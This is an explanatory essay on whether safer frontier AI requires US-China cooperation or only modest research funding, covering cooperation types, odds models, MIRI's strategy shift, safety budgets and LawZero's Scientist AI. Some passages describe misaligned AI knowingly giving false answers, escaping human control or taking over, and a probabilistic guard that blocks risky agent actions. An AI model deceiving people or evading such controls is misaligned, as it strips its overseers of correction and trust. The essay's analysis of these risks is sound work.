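# Does safer AI need geopolitical cooperation, or only modest funding and focused effort?

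## What the question asks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains them. Most leading developers are American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and most of the rest are Chinese, such as DeepSeek. Several of these developers have said they want to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

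People who think AI is dangerous disagree about the remedy. Some believe that a careful and sufficiently funded technical effort can make AI safe whether or not governments cooperate. Others believe that competition will undo any such effort unless rival states, above all the United States and China, agree on limits. The two sides often misunderstand each other because "safe", "cooperation", "needed" and "modest" can each mean several things.

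The focus on the United States and China is easy to justify. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data on who holds the world's AI hardware, 72% of the computing power for AI since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies produced 30, double the Chinese total for 2024 (The Next Web, 2026). The gap in quality is much narrower. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, Stanford's summary of its yearly survey of the field, puts the best American model only 2.7% ahead of its Chinese rival in March 2026. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes an American lead of around seven months.

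That second figure is more useful here because it gives the lead time, which is how far the front-runner is ahead of the next developer and so how long it can spend on safety before someone overtakes it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, some other country would probably reach the frontier in a couple of years. An agreement between the two would therefore give them much more time than either would gain by pausing alone, but it would still need other countries' cooperation to last.

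### What "safe" covers

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's safety strategy, separates the harms in this debate into four kinds by cause. In misuse, a person tells the system to do harm, as when a hacker uses it to attack a power station. In misalignment, the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, for instance by giving a confident answer that it knows to be false. Mistakes, or accidents, involve no bad intent. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a line because it does not know that the line needs repair. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, companies and AI systems, and fixing any single system would not prevent them.

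*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the field differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts both unreliable systems and loss of human control under malfunctions.

Most of the argument over cooperation concerns misalignment risk, the risk that an AI system with unintended goals causes serious harm or escapes human control. Alignment work tries to prevent this by making a system pursue what its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Scher and colleagues justify the emphasis on misalignment by arguing that humanity could probably survive the other catastrophes, while a misaligned superintelligence could permanently disempower it.

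Structural risks deserve more attention than they usually get. Shah and colleagues leave them out of their strategy because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot supply. A technical plan can therefore meet all its goals without addressing the harms for which cooperation is the most obvious remedy.

### A ladder of cooperation

Geopolitical cooperation means arrangements between states, including rivals, on how companies and governments develop AI. These arrangements can be ranked by how much they require states to give up, from very little to a great deal.

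1. Exchange of information. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, proposes that the United States and China tell each other where their major data centres are and how capable their unreleased systems have become. The *International AI Safety Report* is a milder, many-sided version. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it, and its list of them includes China but not the United States.
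2. Incident hotlines. These let officials ask quickly whether an AI-driven attack or a runaway system is what it looks like. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set one up, as ChinaTechNews reported in *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026).
3. Joint research. Scientists from rival states work on the same safety problem and share what they find. The Cold War precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet teams worked together on ways to check arms control agreements.
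4. Common standards. States agree on what a developer must do before it trains or releases a model, and each enforces the rule at home. The rules can apply to single models, to whole companies or to a country's system of oversight, a division that CeSIA's *International Governance*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, sets out.
5. Verified limits. States cap something they can measure, usually the amount of computation that goes into training a model, and let the others check. Finke imagines a cap that rises in steps as the signatories come to agree that the danger has fallen.
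6. A halt. States stop all work that leads towards superintelligence, for as long as it takes to learn how to build it safely. This is what Scher and colleagues propose, and they think it could last decades.

The line between a limit and a halt is less sharp than it looks in the list, because a strict limit can resemble a halt. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what they estimate went into DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025. Finke points out that a cap on computation alone does not stop progress, even if it is set below common practice, because training data and algorithms keep improving. A halt also has to restrict research, and ideas are much harder to count than chips. Scher and colleagues accept this, and their draft treaty includes interviews with researchers and asylum for whistleblowers.

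A higher rung demands more of states without necessarily making anyone safer, and joint research is the clearest case. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a halt, compares an international safety laboratory to a gathering of alchemists, who can't turn lead into gold together any better than they could separately. The comparison works only if nobody is close to a method for aligning superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are more hopeful about joint research. They argue that it raises the chance that whoever first builds superintelligence knows how to align it, and that it might succeed even if every other form of cooperation fails.

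National regulation does not count as geopolitical cooperation. The European Union's AI Act changes what American companies do, since many find it cheaper to follow one set of rules everywhere, but no government outside the EU had to agree to it. American export controls on advanced chips are harder to classify. The Netherlands and Japan help enforce them, so they are an arrangement between states, but their purpose is to hold back a rival. Anyone who says that AI safety needs geopolitical cooperation means cooperation with that rival.

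Agreements between companies are off the ladder too. So are the safety frameworks that 12 companies published or updated in 2025, in which each made promises only for itself, and the many safety papers that American and Chinese academics write together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) does count academic and commercial ties as cooperation, and finds far more of them than of cooperation between the two governments. The narrower usage is useful because verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, is much harder across that border than inside it. A regulator can search a company's offices and fine it, but a state has no such power over another state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes an opponent that might spend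 billions of dollars on deceiving the inspectors.

### Three things "needed" can mean

"AI safety needs cooperation" might mean that safety is impossible without cooperation. It might instead mean that safety is possible without cooperation but much less likely, or that cooperation is the best use of the next dollar or hour of work.

Let *q* be the chance that states cooperate, *a* the chance that AI turns out safe if they do, and *b* the chance that it turns out safe if they don't. The overall chance of safety is then *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*. The necessity claim is that *b* is zero. The odds claim is that *a* is much larger than *b*. The priority claim is that a dollar spent on raising *q* adds more to the overall chance of safety than a dollar spent on raising *a* or *b*.

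Scher and colleagues come close to the necessity claim, since they see a halt in every country as the only acceptable way to deal with misaligned superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues are closer to the odds claim. They treat none of the disasters they describe as certain, and they want the United States to work on safety both on its own and with China.

Someone can consistently accept one of these claims and reject another. For example, a person who thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out safe with an agreement and a 40% chance without one accepts that an agreement improves the odds but rejects that it is necessary.

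More surprisingly, a person can believe that cooperation is necessary but not that it is the priority. Suppose she thinks that *b* is zero, *a* is 60%, and states have a 10% chance of cooperating. Spending $10 million on diplomacy would raise the chance of cooperation from 10% to 10.01%, which adds 6 in 100,000 to the overall chance of safety. Spending the same sum on technical research would raise *a* from 60% to 60.1%, which adds 10 in 100,000. She should fund the research, even though she thinks it is useless unless states cooperate.

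Conversely, a donor might reject the odds claim and still have good reason to fund cooperation. He might think AI has a 96% chance of turning out fine with cooperation and a 95% chance without it. If ten million dollars would raise the chance of cooperation by two percentage points, because hardly anyone else is paying for it, the donation would add 20 in 100,000 to the chance that AI turns out fine, and he may well find no better use for the money. The figures in all three cases are invented, but they show why evidence that a treaty would help a great deal does not settle where money should go. They also show that research can be good value even if a treaty is still necessary.

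### How much is "modest"?

"Modest funding" also needs a dollar range. If we assume a round $500,000 a year per researcher, including salary and computing, then $3 million a year pays for six people, $300 million for 600, and $3 billion for 6,000. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff in total, so a $3 billion effort would employ more people on safety than those companies employ to build the systems, which is hard to call modest. A few million dollars a year would fund one small institute, and hardly anybody claims that would be enough.

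Modest funding, then, means hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which is still tiny by the industry's standards. By Lynch's figures, private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, and $300 million is about 0.1% of that. In 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* described the world's capital spending on AI as approaching $1 trillion a year, and $300 million is about 0.03% of that. Someone who uses "modest" to mean billions is making a different and more cautious claim.

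### Two imagined worlds

Whether these definitions do any work is easiest to see in cases much simpler than the real one.

If a single company trained every frontier model and had no rival within ten years of it, there would be no race dynamics, meaning the pressure on competing developers to give up safety for speed because another might get there first. The company could stop for as long as it liked. It might still build a misaligned system out of carelessness or ignorance, but its own government could regulate carelessness, and a treaty would not supply the knowledge it lacked. Verified limits between states would therefore do almost nothing to prevent misalignment in this case.

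Other governments would still want a lot from cooperation. An accident could harm their citizens, so they would ask for information and a hotline. They would also fear whoever controlled the company. Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States, and that states have gone to war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The monopoly would last only if other states refrained from starting their own projects, and they would presumably want a share of the benefits or some say over the technology in return.

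The alignment tax is the extra expense, delay or lost performance that a developer accepts by building the safe version of a system. If two rival states, each with its own frontier developer, had a method that reliably aligned any system with no alignment tax, both would use it out of self-interest. An AI that pursues its own goals would not help either state beat the other. Neither would need to inspect the other, because cheating would gain nothing. Misalignment risk would stay low however hard they raced.

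People could still do harm with AI that obeys them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that aligned AI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. The AI race could also start a war if one side believed the other was about to gain a decisive lead. The United States and China would benefit from a hotline, joint action against criminals and terrorists, and promises like the one their leaders made in November 2024 to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands.

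If only one of the rivals had the free method, cooperation would matter for misalignment again. But the side with the method would only need to explain it to the other, which is the least demanding form of cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues describe a similar case from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock that prevents unauthorised nuclear detonation. The lock was simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

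Preventing misalignment is a reason for rivals to agree to a treaty with verified limits only if there is more than one developer and the safe method either puts developers who use it at a disadvantage or hasn't been found yet. If the safe method adds six months to development, a developer with a seven-month lead can use it and stay ahead, but one with a three-month lead has to choose between using it and staying ahead.

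## The argument that funding and focused effort are enough

People who think safe AI does not require an agreement between rivals tend to defend one part of their case at a time, but the whole case has four premises.

1. A limited but well-directed effort can find out how to build safe AI.
2. The safe method will be cheap enough that developers use it without anyone forcing them.
3. One careful developer, or a few, will be enough, whatever the others do.
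4. A given cut in risk is easier to get from research than from diplomacy.

The first premise is less bold than it sounds, because even pessimists rarely think alignment is impossible. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued that researchers usually either solve a clean algorithmic problem within ten years or prove it has no solution. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on the field, accepted that pattern in *Why AI Risk Might Be Solved without Additional Intervention* (2020) but doubted that AI risk fits it, because nobody has stated the problem formally without relying on intuitive ideas.

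The other three also have some merit. Customers want AI that does what they ask, so some alignment work pays for itself. A careful company in the lead could use its aligned AI to defend everyone else against badly built systems. And a research programme can start as soon as a funder and some scientists agree, whereas a treaty has to wait for the US and Chinese governments to agree.

"Safe" here means safe from misalignment, since none of the four premises deals with misuse.

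### Which premises carry the conclusion

The conclusion does not depend on all four premises. The first is necessary because somebody has to find a safe method. That method can then prevent disaster if all developers adopt it because doing so requires little sacrifice, or if one careful developer adopts it and protects the world from the rest. If neither happens, people will build unsafe AI despite knowing how to build it safely.

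Suppose there is a 60% chance that a focused effort finds a safe method. If it does, there is a 50% chance that all developers use it voluntarily, and if they don't, a 40% chance that one careful leader is enough. The chance of safety without an agreement, called *b* earlier, is then 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), which is 42%. A critic who thinks that every premise has to hold would multiply the three numbers, get 12%, and underrate the case badly. (The numbers are made up.)

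At 42%, cooperation is not necessary, but it might still greatly improve the odds. To deny that it might, a person has to be confident that a safe method will be found and used, not just find this plausible.

The fourth premise bears only on priority. Anyone who shows that research is the better buy has not yet shown that it is enough.

### Bensinger and Yudkowsky in 2018

Rob Bensinger put the argument clearly in a forum comment. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American non-profit that had by then spent about 15 years on alignment. He was replying to a researcher who held that strong global coordination is both necessary and sufficient for safety, and that technical work may be neither. Bensinger wrote that solving the technical problem is clearly necessary, while strong coordination before advanced AI arrives is "helpful but not necessary". He also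 thought that cutting the risk by 5% would probably be much harder through coordination than through technical work.

The comment dates from mid-2018. It was posted under a call for grant applications with decisions due in August, and it quotes a passage that seems to come from Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's Capability Amplification Proposal*, published on 19 May 2018.

For the main step of the argument, Bensinger relied on Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. In a podcast conversation that MIRI published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), Yudkowsky described a "big big problem", which is that nobody knows how to make a safe AI, and a "little big problem", which is the arms race. In that race, one country builds responsibly and another copies the code and removes the safeguards. He argued that it makes no difference who wins if no competitor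 can build a safe system.

That is correct, but it shows only that a technical solution is necessary if anyone is going to build superintelligence, not that it is enough. Yudkowsky also called the race a very large problem in its own right. Earlier in the MIRI transcript, he says he worries that the aligned version of a powerful system might take two years longer to build than the sloppy version, not that it would be impossible to build. The American lead today is around six or seven months. Even with that lead, a developer that spent two extra years on safety would finish well over a year after a less careful rival. If Yudkowsky's estimate is right, it is one of the better arguments for an agreement.

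Bensinger answered that nobody can secure the two years. In the other passage he quoted, Yudkowsky argues that no project can get far enough ahead to absorb a large slowdown without near-perfect worldwide surveillance, run by great powers much more trustworthy than the present ones. On that view, researchers must find a safe method that adds little delay, but the view doesn't predict that they will. This weakens the argument that funding and focused effort are enough.

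Bensinger also compared two possible good outcomes. In the first, a leading company builds a sufficiently aligned AI, runs it and "saves the world". In the second, the leaders of the great powers set up a permanent world government that is utopian except that it never allows advanced AI. He considered the first fairly plausible for a good outcome, and the second crazier than any of the ten or hundred most likely good outcomes.

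The second scenario is easy to argue against because it takes the most demanding form of cooperation, a halt, and makes it permanent. A verified cap on computing or a ten-year halt would demand far less. The researcher he was answering had proposed something closer to that, with a ban as a fallback while scientists finished the technical work. Bensinger thought even this was unrealistic.

In the first scenario, an AI that "saves the world" has to stop other people from building dangerous ones, so a company, or the government behind it, has to be willing and able to impose its will on foreign states. *MIRI's Communications Strategy, with the Public and with Us*, a forum essay, argues that an aligned system would probably serve its creators, who would probably lack the nerve or the means to stop everyone else. The result would be several powerful AIs under rival owners, who might well go to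 war.

Bensinger wrote that the coordination problem and the technical problem are both worth working on, and that progress on either one makes the other easier.

### Karnofsky's playbook

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is less sure about nearly everything and proposes a broader programme. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023), he avoids the word "plan" because it suggests that people will fail by default unless they hit several difficult targets. He thinks humanity has a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field never grows. He instead proposes four "plays": alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. He thinks a little success with any of them would help a little, and for the first three he also describes a success big enough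 to put humanity in a good position even if the rest go badly.

For alignment research, the big success would be a technique that works on systems far more capable than people and that a company can use without a large alignment tax. He thinks this is unlikely to come soon. For the careful company, the big success would be a lead of several months, during which it sets its first roughly human-level AIs to work on alignment.

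This second idea makes the first premise much easier to believe. Human researchers would have to align an AI about as capable as themselves, rather than a superintelligence, and could then let it do much of the remaining research. Karnofsky thinks aligning such an AI could be trivial or extremely hard. A lead of several months is also roughly what the front-runner now has. The timing could still be very tight, since Karnofsky accepts that human-level AI might arrive only months before far more capable systems.

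The most unusual part of Karnofsky's argument is how he thinks international standards could develop. First, a few companies adopt a voluntary rule, such as not deploying any model that could copy itself and survive unaided unless they have strong evidence that it is safe. Auditors and test designers appear, and governments hire them and turn their methods into law. The United States then enforces the law abroad, using measures that range from threats of sanctions to cyberwarfare. Karnofsky argues that people dismiss international standards too quickly because they assume standards require treaties.

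Such a scheme would not require China's cooperation, but it would hardly be a technical fix. Threats that work on a small country may not work on a nuclear power that makes some of its own AI chips, and a cyberattack on Chinese data centres could start the kind of conflict that Rendall and colleagues fear. The scheme is most convincing as a way to make third countries comply once the two leading powers agree.

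Karnofsky discloses that his wife is president of Anthropic and owns significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The disclosure is most relevant to his support for a careful AI company, which he calls the trickiest item on the list and the one that could do the most damage.

### Fox's case for spending while policy is stuck

In *When AI Policy Is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, Philip Fox (2025) of the KIRA Center, a think tank in Berlin, defends research spending without assuming that it will succeed. His argument starts with politics. In a 2024 survey, 75% of American adults preferred safe development of AI to racing ahead as fast as possible, but few of them cared enough to put the issue on the political agenda. Politicians therefore had little to gain from strict rules. Fox expected some shock to raise public concern within one to three years. He also thought that AI companies had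 reason to use the time before then to make themselves hard to regulate later, for instance by becoming too important to the economy or the armed forces.

He argues that funding for alignment research can win political approval more easily than regulation can, because it is cheap and nonpartisan. He estimates that the world spends less than $400 million a year on alignment. To get this figure, he adds $100 million for government AI safety institutes to an outside estimate of $176 million for everyone else, then leaves a generous margin. He proposes a Global Alignment Fund, to which 11 countries would each give the equivalent of 1% of their government research and development spending. He estimates this would raise global alignment spending almost tenfold.

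Almost ten times $400 million is nearly $4 billion a year, well beyond "modest" funding. The fund would also be a form of cooperation between states, since governments would pool money for joint research. None of the contributors he names is a rival of the United States, although he hopes the fund might set a precedent for work with China.

Fox says that alignment may be unsolvable. He thinks a large programme would be useful even if it failed, because scientists could then tell governments that they had tried hard without success. So he does not hold the first premise, and he holds the fourth only while policy is stuck. Someone who thinks a treaty is indispensable could even see his fund as a way to collect evidence for one.

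### Would either be enough alone?

In a 2023 forum discussion, one participant argued that success at either alignment or governance would mostly be enough. He reasoned that governments competent enough to stop everyone from building dangerous AI could delay it for as long as they liked. If researchers had a complete technical solution to alignment, they would control the first powerful systems, and he mostly trusted them to use those systems well.

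Some replies criticized that trust. One person pointed out that without governance, everyone depends on the lead researcher, or whoever else is in control, to turn down nearly unlimited power. Others doubted that researchers would be in control, because physicists had little say over the hydrogen bomb.

In a more damaging reply, another participant agreed that the claim holds for perfect solutions but said nobody will get one. This person instead expected a badly organised international effort and AI that is only just aligned enough, which together might hold off disaster for a while. If both are that weak, a failure in either could be fatal. The first participant did not really disagree. He said both of his worlds were hypothetical and wanted people to pursue both solutions at once.

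The reply is that research and an agreement could succeed together where either alone would fail. Yudkowsky guesses that the safe version requires 24 extra months. If the careful developer has a seven-month lead, research that halves the delay to 12 months still leaves it five months short. An agreement that adds six months to the lead, with no progress in research, leaves it 11 months short. With both, the developer has 13 months to do 12 months of extra work.

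In other cases, either research or diplomacy is enough without the other. No agreement is needed if research cuts the delay to three months, because the existing lead covers it, and research doesn't need to shorten the delay if an agreement provides ten years. Whether one can replace the other therefore depends on how well each goes, which nobody knows in advance.

### How MIRI changed sides

MIRI has changed its mind about AI more than once. Its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they believed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It started a new, engineering-heavy research programme in 2017 and announced in December 2020 that it had largely failed.

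In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main work. Its new first objective, set out in its mission and strategy update (2024), was to make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues came out of this work. In its end-of-year update (2024), MIRI says more bluntly that alignment research, at MIRI and elsewhere, has gone far too slowly, and that an extinction-level catastrophe is extremely likely without an international government effort to suspend frontier research. Bensinger is among the people thanked in that update for help with drafting it.

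MIRI gave up the first premise because it concluded that nobody would solve alignment in time, though not that alignment is impossible. This changed its view of the fourth premise, but it describes its policy efforts as very unlikely to succeed, though less unlikely than any other plan it knows of. In a reply in the comments, a commenter who is apparently a member of staff says that without the premise that alignment won't be solved in time, they would be much less keen on government intervention.

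Hope for a technical solution in time had fallen, and the public had proved easier to reach than MIRI expected. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a shutdown was the most-read page on *Time*'s website for a week. The majority leader opened a US Senate forum by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. These are signs that people were paying attention, but attention falls far short of an agreement between two rival states.

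MIRI's failure is also weaker evidence against the first premise than it might seem. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, enough for perhaps 11 to 15 researchers at roughly $500,000 each, so its results are little guide to what $300 million a year would achieve. MIRI replies that most of the much larger field works on questions that miss the core difficulty, so more money would fund more of the wrong research. One commenter on the strategy update drew the opposite conclusion. The commenter guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach, many of them with similar assumptions, and argued that so few attempts can't show that the problem is out of reach.

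A colleague at MIRI, identified as Lisa, also dissents in a footnote to the update. Lisa argues that MIRI's advantage lies in research, and that for the next few years it would achieve more by influencing AI companies and building scientific consensus than by hoping for substantial regulation.

### Is research the cheaper way to cut risk?

Bensinger's comparison sounds like something that one could check. In practice it is hard even to state.

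"A 5% cut in risk" might mean five percentage points or a twentieth of whatever the risk is. If the risk is 56%, a twentieth of it is only 2.8 points. Either way, the comparison requires a common unit, and the obvious one is the overall chance of safety, *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*, where *q* is the chance that states cooperate, and *a* and *b* are the chances of safety with and without cooperation. For small changes, the gain is

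(*a* − *b*)Δ*q* + *q*Δ*a* + (1 − *q*)Δ*b*,

where Δ means "the change in". Diplomacy works through the first term and research through the other two.

Suppose *a* is 80% and *b* is 40%. Raising the chance of cooperation by one point adds 0.4 points to the chance of safety. Research that raises both *a* and *b* by one point adds a full point, however likely cooperation is. To match that for the same money, diplomats would have to raise the chance of cooperation by 2.5 points, or by ten points if *b* were 70%. The fourth premise therefore depends on the others, because the more confident someone is that research will succeed alone, the less an agreement is worth to them.

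If race dynamics would stop developers from using any safe method, research raises *a* but leaves *b* at zero. With a 10% chance of cooperation, a one-point rise in *a* then adds only 0.1 points of safety, while a one-point rise in the chance of cooperation adds 0.8 points.

A fair comparison would also have to count the downsides of both approaches in the same way. Beyond the $10 million that a treaty campaign or a research grant might spend, it would include what the world would lose if a treaty delayed useful AI, and the alignment tax on developers who use the research. Some safety research also helps companies build more capable systems, and a few critics think this adds more danger than the research removes. An agreement might also have benefits, such as a lower risk of war, that a calculation about misalignment would leave out.

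No such comparison exists, because nobody has observed how the risk from superintelligence responds to spending, and a treaty campaign that raises the chance of success from 10% to 11% looks the same as one that does nothing. People rely on intuition instead, and their estimates can change quickly. One forum participant guessed that a thousandfold increase in safety effort would remove about 5% of the risk, then reconsidered and said that 20% seemed reasonable. *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, a donor's careful account of a similar choice, puts 70% credence on reducing existential risk being a higher priority than research into which causes matter most. That is an honest way to report a judgement, but it doesn't estimate how much a dollar would achieve in either area.

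The half of the premise that most people accept, that coordination is extremely hard, is also open to question. Grace (2026), in *An Easy Coordination Problem?*, asks what exactly makes it hard, given that four of the people who seem to be giving in to the arms race themselves say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity.

Karnofsky avoids the comparison. He thinks personal fit is a reasonable way for most people to choose among his four plays. That is sensible advice for a mathematician or a former arms-control negotiator, but it doesn't much help a government or foundation that has to divide a budget among the four.

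## What safety research costs and what it has achieved

Until recently, too little money had gone into AI safety research to test the claim that a limited but well-directed effort can find out how to build safe AI. The field's largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which Karnofsky co-founded as Open Philanthropy. According to Transformer's news report *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, it funded only about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024.

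The funder's own figure for 2024 is $168 million, 14 times as much. That total, from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, also covers security and "fieldbuilding", which means bringing new people and organisations into safety work. People can make the field look underfunded or well funded by choosing which figure to quote.

### Who pays, and for what

Safety funding has since grown faster than investment in AI, though from a tiny base. The widest count comes from *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of 11 philanthropic funders. Many of its figures are best guesses, and it sometimes counts the same money twice when one funder gives to another. It also uses "safety" broadly, so the total includes campaigns to restrict AI, research on the welfare of AI systems and the OpenAI Foundation's work on biosecurity.

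The industry figures are too broad in a different way. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker* takes the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta from their filings, which don't separate AI data centres from others. Much of that hardware is used to serve customers, not to develop new models.

| Money | 2025 | 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion expected | Commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
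| All funders in *AI safety funder bulletin* | about $550 million | about $1.8 billion expected | Philanthropy for AI safety in the broad sense |
| Private AI funding, from AIAIAI.FYI | $211 billion | about $488 billion by September | Venture investment worldwide |
| Four American companies, from AIAIAI.FYI | $376 billion | $497 billion by September | Capital spending, mostly on data centres |

If the four companies keep spending at their recent pace through the end of the year, philanthropic spending on safety will equal about 0.26% of their capital spending in 2026, up from about 0.15% in 2025.

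These totals leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety research, which may be one of the largest items. Michael Dickens, who reviewed parts of the field for the research group Rethink Priorities, calls that investment significant but gives no number. If the leading companies assigned 5% to 20% (a guessed range) of their roughly 5,000 technical staff to safety, that would be 250 to 1,000 people, at a cost of $125 million to $500 million a year.

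By most of these counts, the world already spends more than $300 million a year on safety, so a modest effort is under way. It hasn't yet produced a method that could reliably align a superintelligence. This is only weak evidence that modest funding and focused effort aren't enough, because most of the money arrived in the past two years, and a doctoral student who began in 2024 would not have finished yet.

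The funders themselves don't think they have spent enough. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025) called efforts to reduce the risks "profoundly underfunded". The article was an appeal to other donors, which gave the organisation a reason to emphasise the shortage, but its later funding was consistent with that view. In August 2026 alone it committed slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

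Some people in AI safety now worry about the field getting too much money. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, warns of a "funding shock" and asks how much new money the field could use well. One reason to ask is that the 11 funders have only about 110 staff between them, so each staff member would have to give away more than $16 million this year.

The money may also disappear as quickly as it came, because many donors hold their wealth in AI companies or in businesses that depend on them. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked colleagues how likely the frontier developers are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One reported getting an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would personally have guessed higher. Another pointed out that safety funding would matter less after such a crash, presumably because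 the technology would also slow down. Even so, a project that loses its funding halfway through can't easily resume when the boom returns.

### LawZero and a system without goals

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, launched a non-profit called LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) reports that it then had 15 people and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months. By February 2026 it was looking for money to employ more than 200 people, according to Hemmadi's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (2026).

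In September, Canada and Germany promised LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars, a little over US$200 million, according to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026). LawZero (2026) itself announced "up to" that sum. The money will pay for a larger research team, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada. It would cover 200 people for about two years if each cost US$500,000 a year.

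Most developers train a capable system and then try to give it the right goals. LawZero wants to build a system with no goals, called Scientist AI, which only estimates how likely statements are to be true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 paper that proposed this design, starts from the observation that several explanations usually fit the same evidence. A system that settles on one of them will be overconfident and sometimes dangerously wrong. Scientist AI should instead keep considering many explanations and give more weight to those that are simple and fit the data.

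*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes how this would work. The first step is to convert the training data into statements and label each one as a direct observation or a claim somebody made. If a salesman writes that his product is harmless, the system learns only that he wrote this. An ordinary language model learns to continue text the way people would, including people who lie to get what they want, and the labels are meant to prevent that.

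Next, the system updates a set of initial probabilities, *P*₀, on the labelled data, *D*ₙ. The result is a Bayesian posterior, *P*ₙ = *P*₀(· | *D*ₙ), the probabilities that an ideally consistent reasoner would hold after seeing all the evidence. Nobody can compute these exactly for a dataset of this size, so a neural network, *Q*, approximates them. When someone asks about a statement *y* in a context *x*, the network gives *Q*(*y* | *x*) as its estimate of the exact value, *P*ₙ(*y* | *x*). It can do this in one step or by averaging over possible explanations that a second component proposes.

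A system that only answers questions would be of limited use to a company that wants AI to act, so LawZero proposes using its system, Scientist AI, as a guard on AI agents. Suppose an agent is about to delete a set of backups, and the operator has set a 1% limit on the chance of serious harm. If Scientist AI estimates a 3% chance, the guard blocks the deletion.

The 2026 paper gives two semi-formal arguments, one that the predictions will be accurate and the other that they will be safe to use. Both assume that the system is honest, meaning that *Q* stays close to *P*ₙ. That is a much clearer standard than "does what its developers intend", and it is the best feature of the proposal. The weak point is that training may not produce a network that meets this standard. A network could be close to the ideal on millions of ordinary questions but far from it on a rare question about a new kind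 of attack, where nobody knows the right answer and a mistake would do the most harm.

The main results so far are theoretical. LawZero published this safety argument in July 2026, and its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the argument as a new mathematical framework. Later that month LawZero (2026) announced a gift of computing resources from the chip company NVIDIA to train and test the core components at scale. In September LawZero still needed computing power to pursue its research at full scale. It has not yet shown that a large version of its design works.

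Bengio heads one of the best-funded independent alignment programmes, but he does not act as if research will be enough. Riehl notes that he has signed several open letters, including one that called for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. He can consistently support both research and a ban, but such a ban would be unnecessary if the first argument were right.

His funding also involves a small amount of cooperation between states. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) lists LawZero's work as an area the two countries might pursue together. Their alliance aims to make both less dependent on foreign technology. Joint research is far easier to arrange between friendly countries like these than between rivals.

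### Sixty small bets

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical staff, instead supports many ideas at once through its Alignment Project. The project began in July 2025 with £15 million and had £27 million, about $36 million, by February 2026. The money comes from governments, foundations and companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

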